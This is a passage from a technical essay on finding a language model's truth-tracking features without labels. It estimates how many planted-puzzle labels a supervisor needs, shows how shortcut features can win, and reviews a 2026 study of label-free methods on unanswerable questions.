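If the true feature makes mistakes, a rival can beat it by luck. For each label, the supervisor can count +1 if only the true feature is right, −1 if only the rival is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these counts is the gap g between the two accuracies. *Hoeffding's inequality*, a standard bound on how far a sum of independent, bounded numbers strays from its average, puts the chance that the total is zero or less at no more than e^(−ng²/2). For K candidates and an error rate δ, it is therefore enough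 to have

n = 2 ln((K − 1)/δ) / g²

At 90% accuracy, the gap over a chance-level rival is 0.4, so n = 2 × 11.54 / 0.16, or about 145. At 65% accuracy, the gap is 0.15 and n is about 1,026. The table gives the number of labels needed for a 1% error rate.

| Share of answers the model knows | Accuracy of the true feature | 8 candidates | 1,024 candidates | About a million candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
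| 100% | 100% | 10 | 17 | 27 |
| 80% | 90% | 82 | 145 | 231 |
| 30% | 65% | 583 | 1,026 | 1,642 |
| 10% | 55% | 5,241 | 9,229 | 14,775 |

The number of labels needed depends much less on the number of candidates than on how much the model knows. Going from eight candidates to a million roughly triples it, but going from a model that knows 80% of the answers to one that knows 10% multiplies it by 64. Hoeffding's bound can overstate the number needed. If the other candidates' mistakes are unrelated to the true feature's, a sharper calculation gives 52 labels instead of 145, and 496 instead of 1,026.

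GPT-5's 3-SAT scores suggest that a supervisor should use the smallest puzzles that people can't solve. If GPT-5 guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, it gets a quarter of those pairs right by luck. It would then know about 72% of the answers with 25 variables, where it scored 79%, and about 13% with 50, where it scored 35%. For 1,024 candidates, Hoeffding's bound gives about 180 labels with 25 variables and 5,200 with 50, though the second figure is rough because few of the 50-variable runs finished.

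Step 5 is necessary because the best of many useless features can score well by chance. If none of the 1,024 candidates tracks the truth, the highest score on 100 labels will typically be about 66%, the same as for a model that knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest. On new labels, that feature will score about 50%. By the formula given earlier for detecting shortcuts, about 85 new labels are enough to distinguish 65% from chance with 80% power.

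A search that doesn't distinguish "true" from "false" also leaves two ways to read each candidate. Scoring both doubles the list, which raises the best case from 17 labels to 18. Using labels to choose between them can make a feature look better than it is. Mallen and colleagues tested probes with random weights, using labels only to choose which way to read them, and some distinguished true from false answers reasonably well. Rival features in a real model may therefore do better than chance. If the true feature scores 90% and its rivals 80%, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and testing 1,024 candidates takes about 2,300 labels.

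### When a shortcut beats knowledge

Extra labels can't compensate for a leaky generator. Suppose a supervisor uses naively planted 3-SAT formulas at 5.5 clauses per variable, where a majority vote over signs gives the right value for 72% of the variables. The model knows 30% of the answers and guesses the rest without using the vote. The feature that represents the model's belief then scores 65%, while a feature that only tracks whether a variable appears more often plain or negated scores 72%.

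The supervisor will keep the wrong feature. If the two features' mistakes are unrelated, the vote feature scores higher about 84% of the time with 100 labels, and more than 99.9% of the time with 1,026. More labels from the same generator, old or new, make the wrong choice more certain. The belief feature would score higher only if the model knew more than 44% of the answers.

One reply is that a belief formed from a cue is still a belief. A person who expects rain because they see dark clouds believes it will rain, and a model that counts signs and concludes that variable 17 is probably true believes that it is. This is correct as far as it goes. If the model uses the vote for the 70% of statements it can't solve, its belief is right for 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.72, or about 80%, of all statements. The feature for belief then matches the labels more often than the feature for the vote does, and the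 planting bias has made the belief feature easier to find.

The model's belief and the vote are also easy to tell apart in that case. They agree whenever the model relies on the vote, and when they disagree, the belief is right. They disagree when the model knows the answer and the vote is wrong, which happens about 8.4% of the time. With 53 labels, there is a 99% chance of seeing at least one disagreement.

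The cue therefore does harm only when a feature other than the model's belief encodes it. This could easily happen, because a model may track how often each variable appears, as it does many things in a text, without having learned that these counts are evidence about the hidden solution. A model trained on naively planted formulas would probably have learned this. Nobody appears to have tested which happens in practice.

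The supervisor can run the deletion test on the winning feature. Its score will fall to chance if it tracks an answer that the model found by solving the puzzle, but will stay the same if it tracks the vote. The supervisor can also mix puzzle families and require a candidate to beat chance in every family instead of on average, because counts of plain and negated variables don't predict anything about squares modulo a semiprime.

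The supervisor could also reverse the ranking by scoring each candidate only on the 30% of statements about which that candidate is most confident. This works only if the feature for belief is confident when the model knows the answer and unsure when the model is guessing. The feature will then be right on all of the statements it is scored on. The vote is most reliable when a variable's plain and negated appearances differ widely in number, but it would still be right on only about 88% of its most confident 30%.

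### Confidence on impossible questions

In a February 2026 study, Canavan and colleagues tested whether existing methods can recognise questions that a model can't settle. They mixed solutions to school maths problems with political value judgements, which have no factual answer. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and value judgements scores in between. They used Llama 3.1 70B without any written reasoning.

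Some methods did well on the maths alone, with an AUROC above 0.8. To measure confidence, Canavan and colleagues calculated the share of variation in scores that came from the maths rather than the political claims, weighting the two equally. A method whose scores varied equally on both would get about 50%, and an ideal method would get close to 100%. Every method that used no labels for the task itself got less than 60%.

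*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives two explanations. Some of the label-free methods had learned to distinguish maths from politics, so their scores had little to do with truth. Others treated the political claims like ordinary factual questions. One method, which repeatedly fed the model's own answers back to it as examples, marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

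Mixing school maths with politics is artificial, as they acknowledge, and their differences made the first mistake easier to make. But a supervisor who mixes solvable and unsolvable puzzles could run into the same problem. If half the semiprimes had 30 digits and half had 600, a label-free search might find a feature for length. The supervisor should therefore keep the puzzles as similar as possible during the search.

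Unsolvable puzzles are useful later, for checking the remaining candidates. A statement about a 2048-bit semiprime is clearly too hard, whereas someone would have to judge whether a vague research question is. If a candidate gives such statements scores near 0 or 1, its confidence on other questions means little. The study's own comparison methods suggest a stricter check, which is to train a probe on labelled statements with a target of one half for the unsolvable ones.

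The study also tested how a prominent feature other than truth affects the methods. Adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, even though the character was right only half the time. Changing the tense of a solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. Label-free methods seem to find whatever stands out most in the model's activations, so the candidates will probably include some prominent features unrelated to truth.

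Planted labels come in equal numbers of true and false, which helps when the real task has few examples of one kind. Canavan and colleagues tried to detect malicious computer commands when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. Most methods never got above an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained only on labelled comparisons of two numbers reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version. Success on puzzles may likewise not carry over to ordinary facts.
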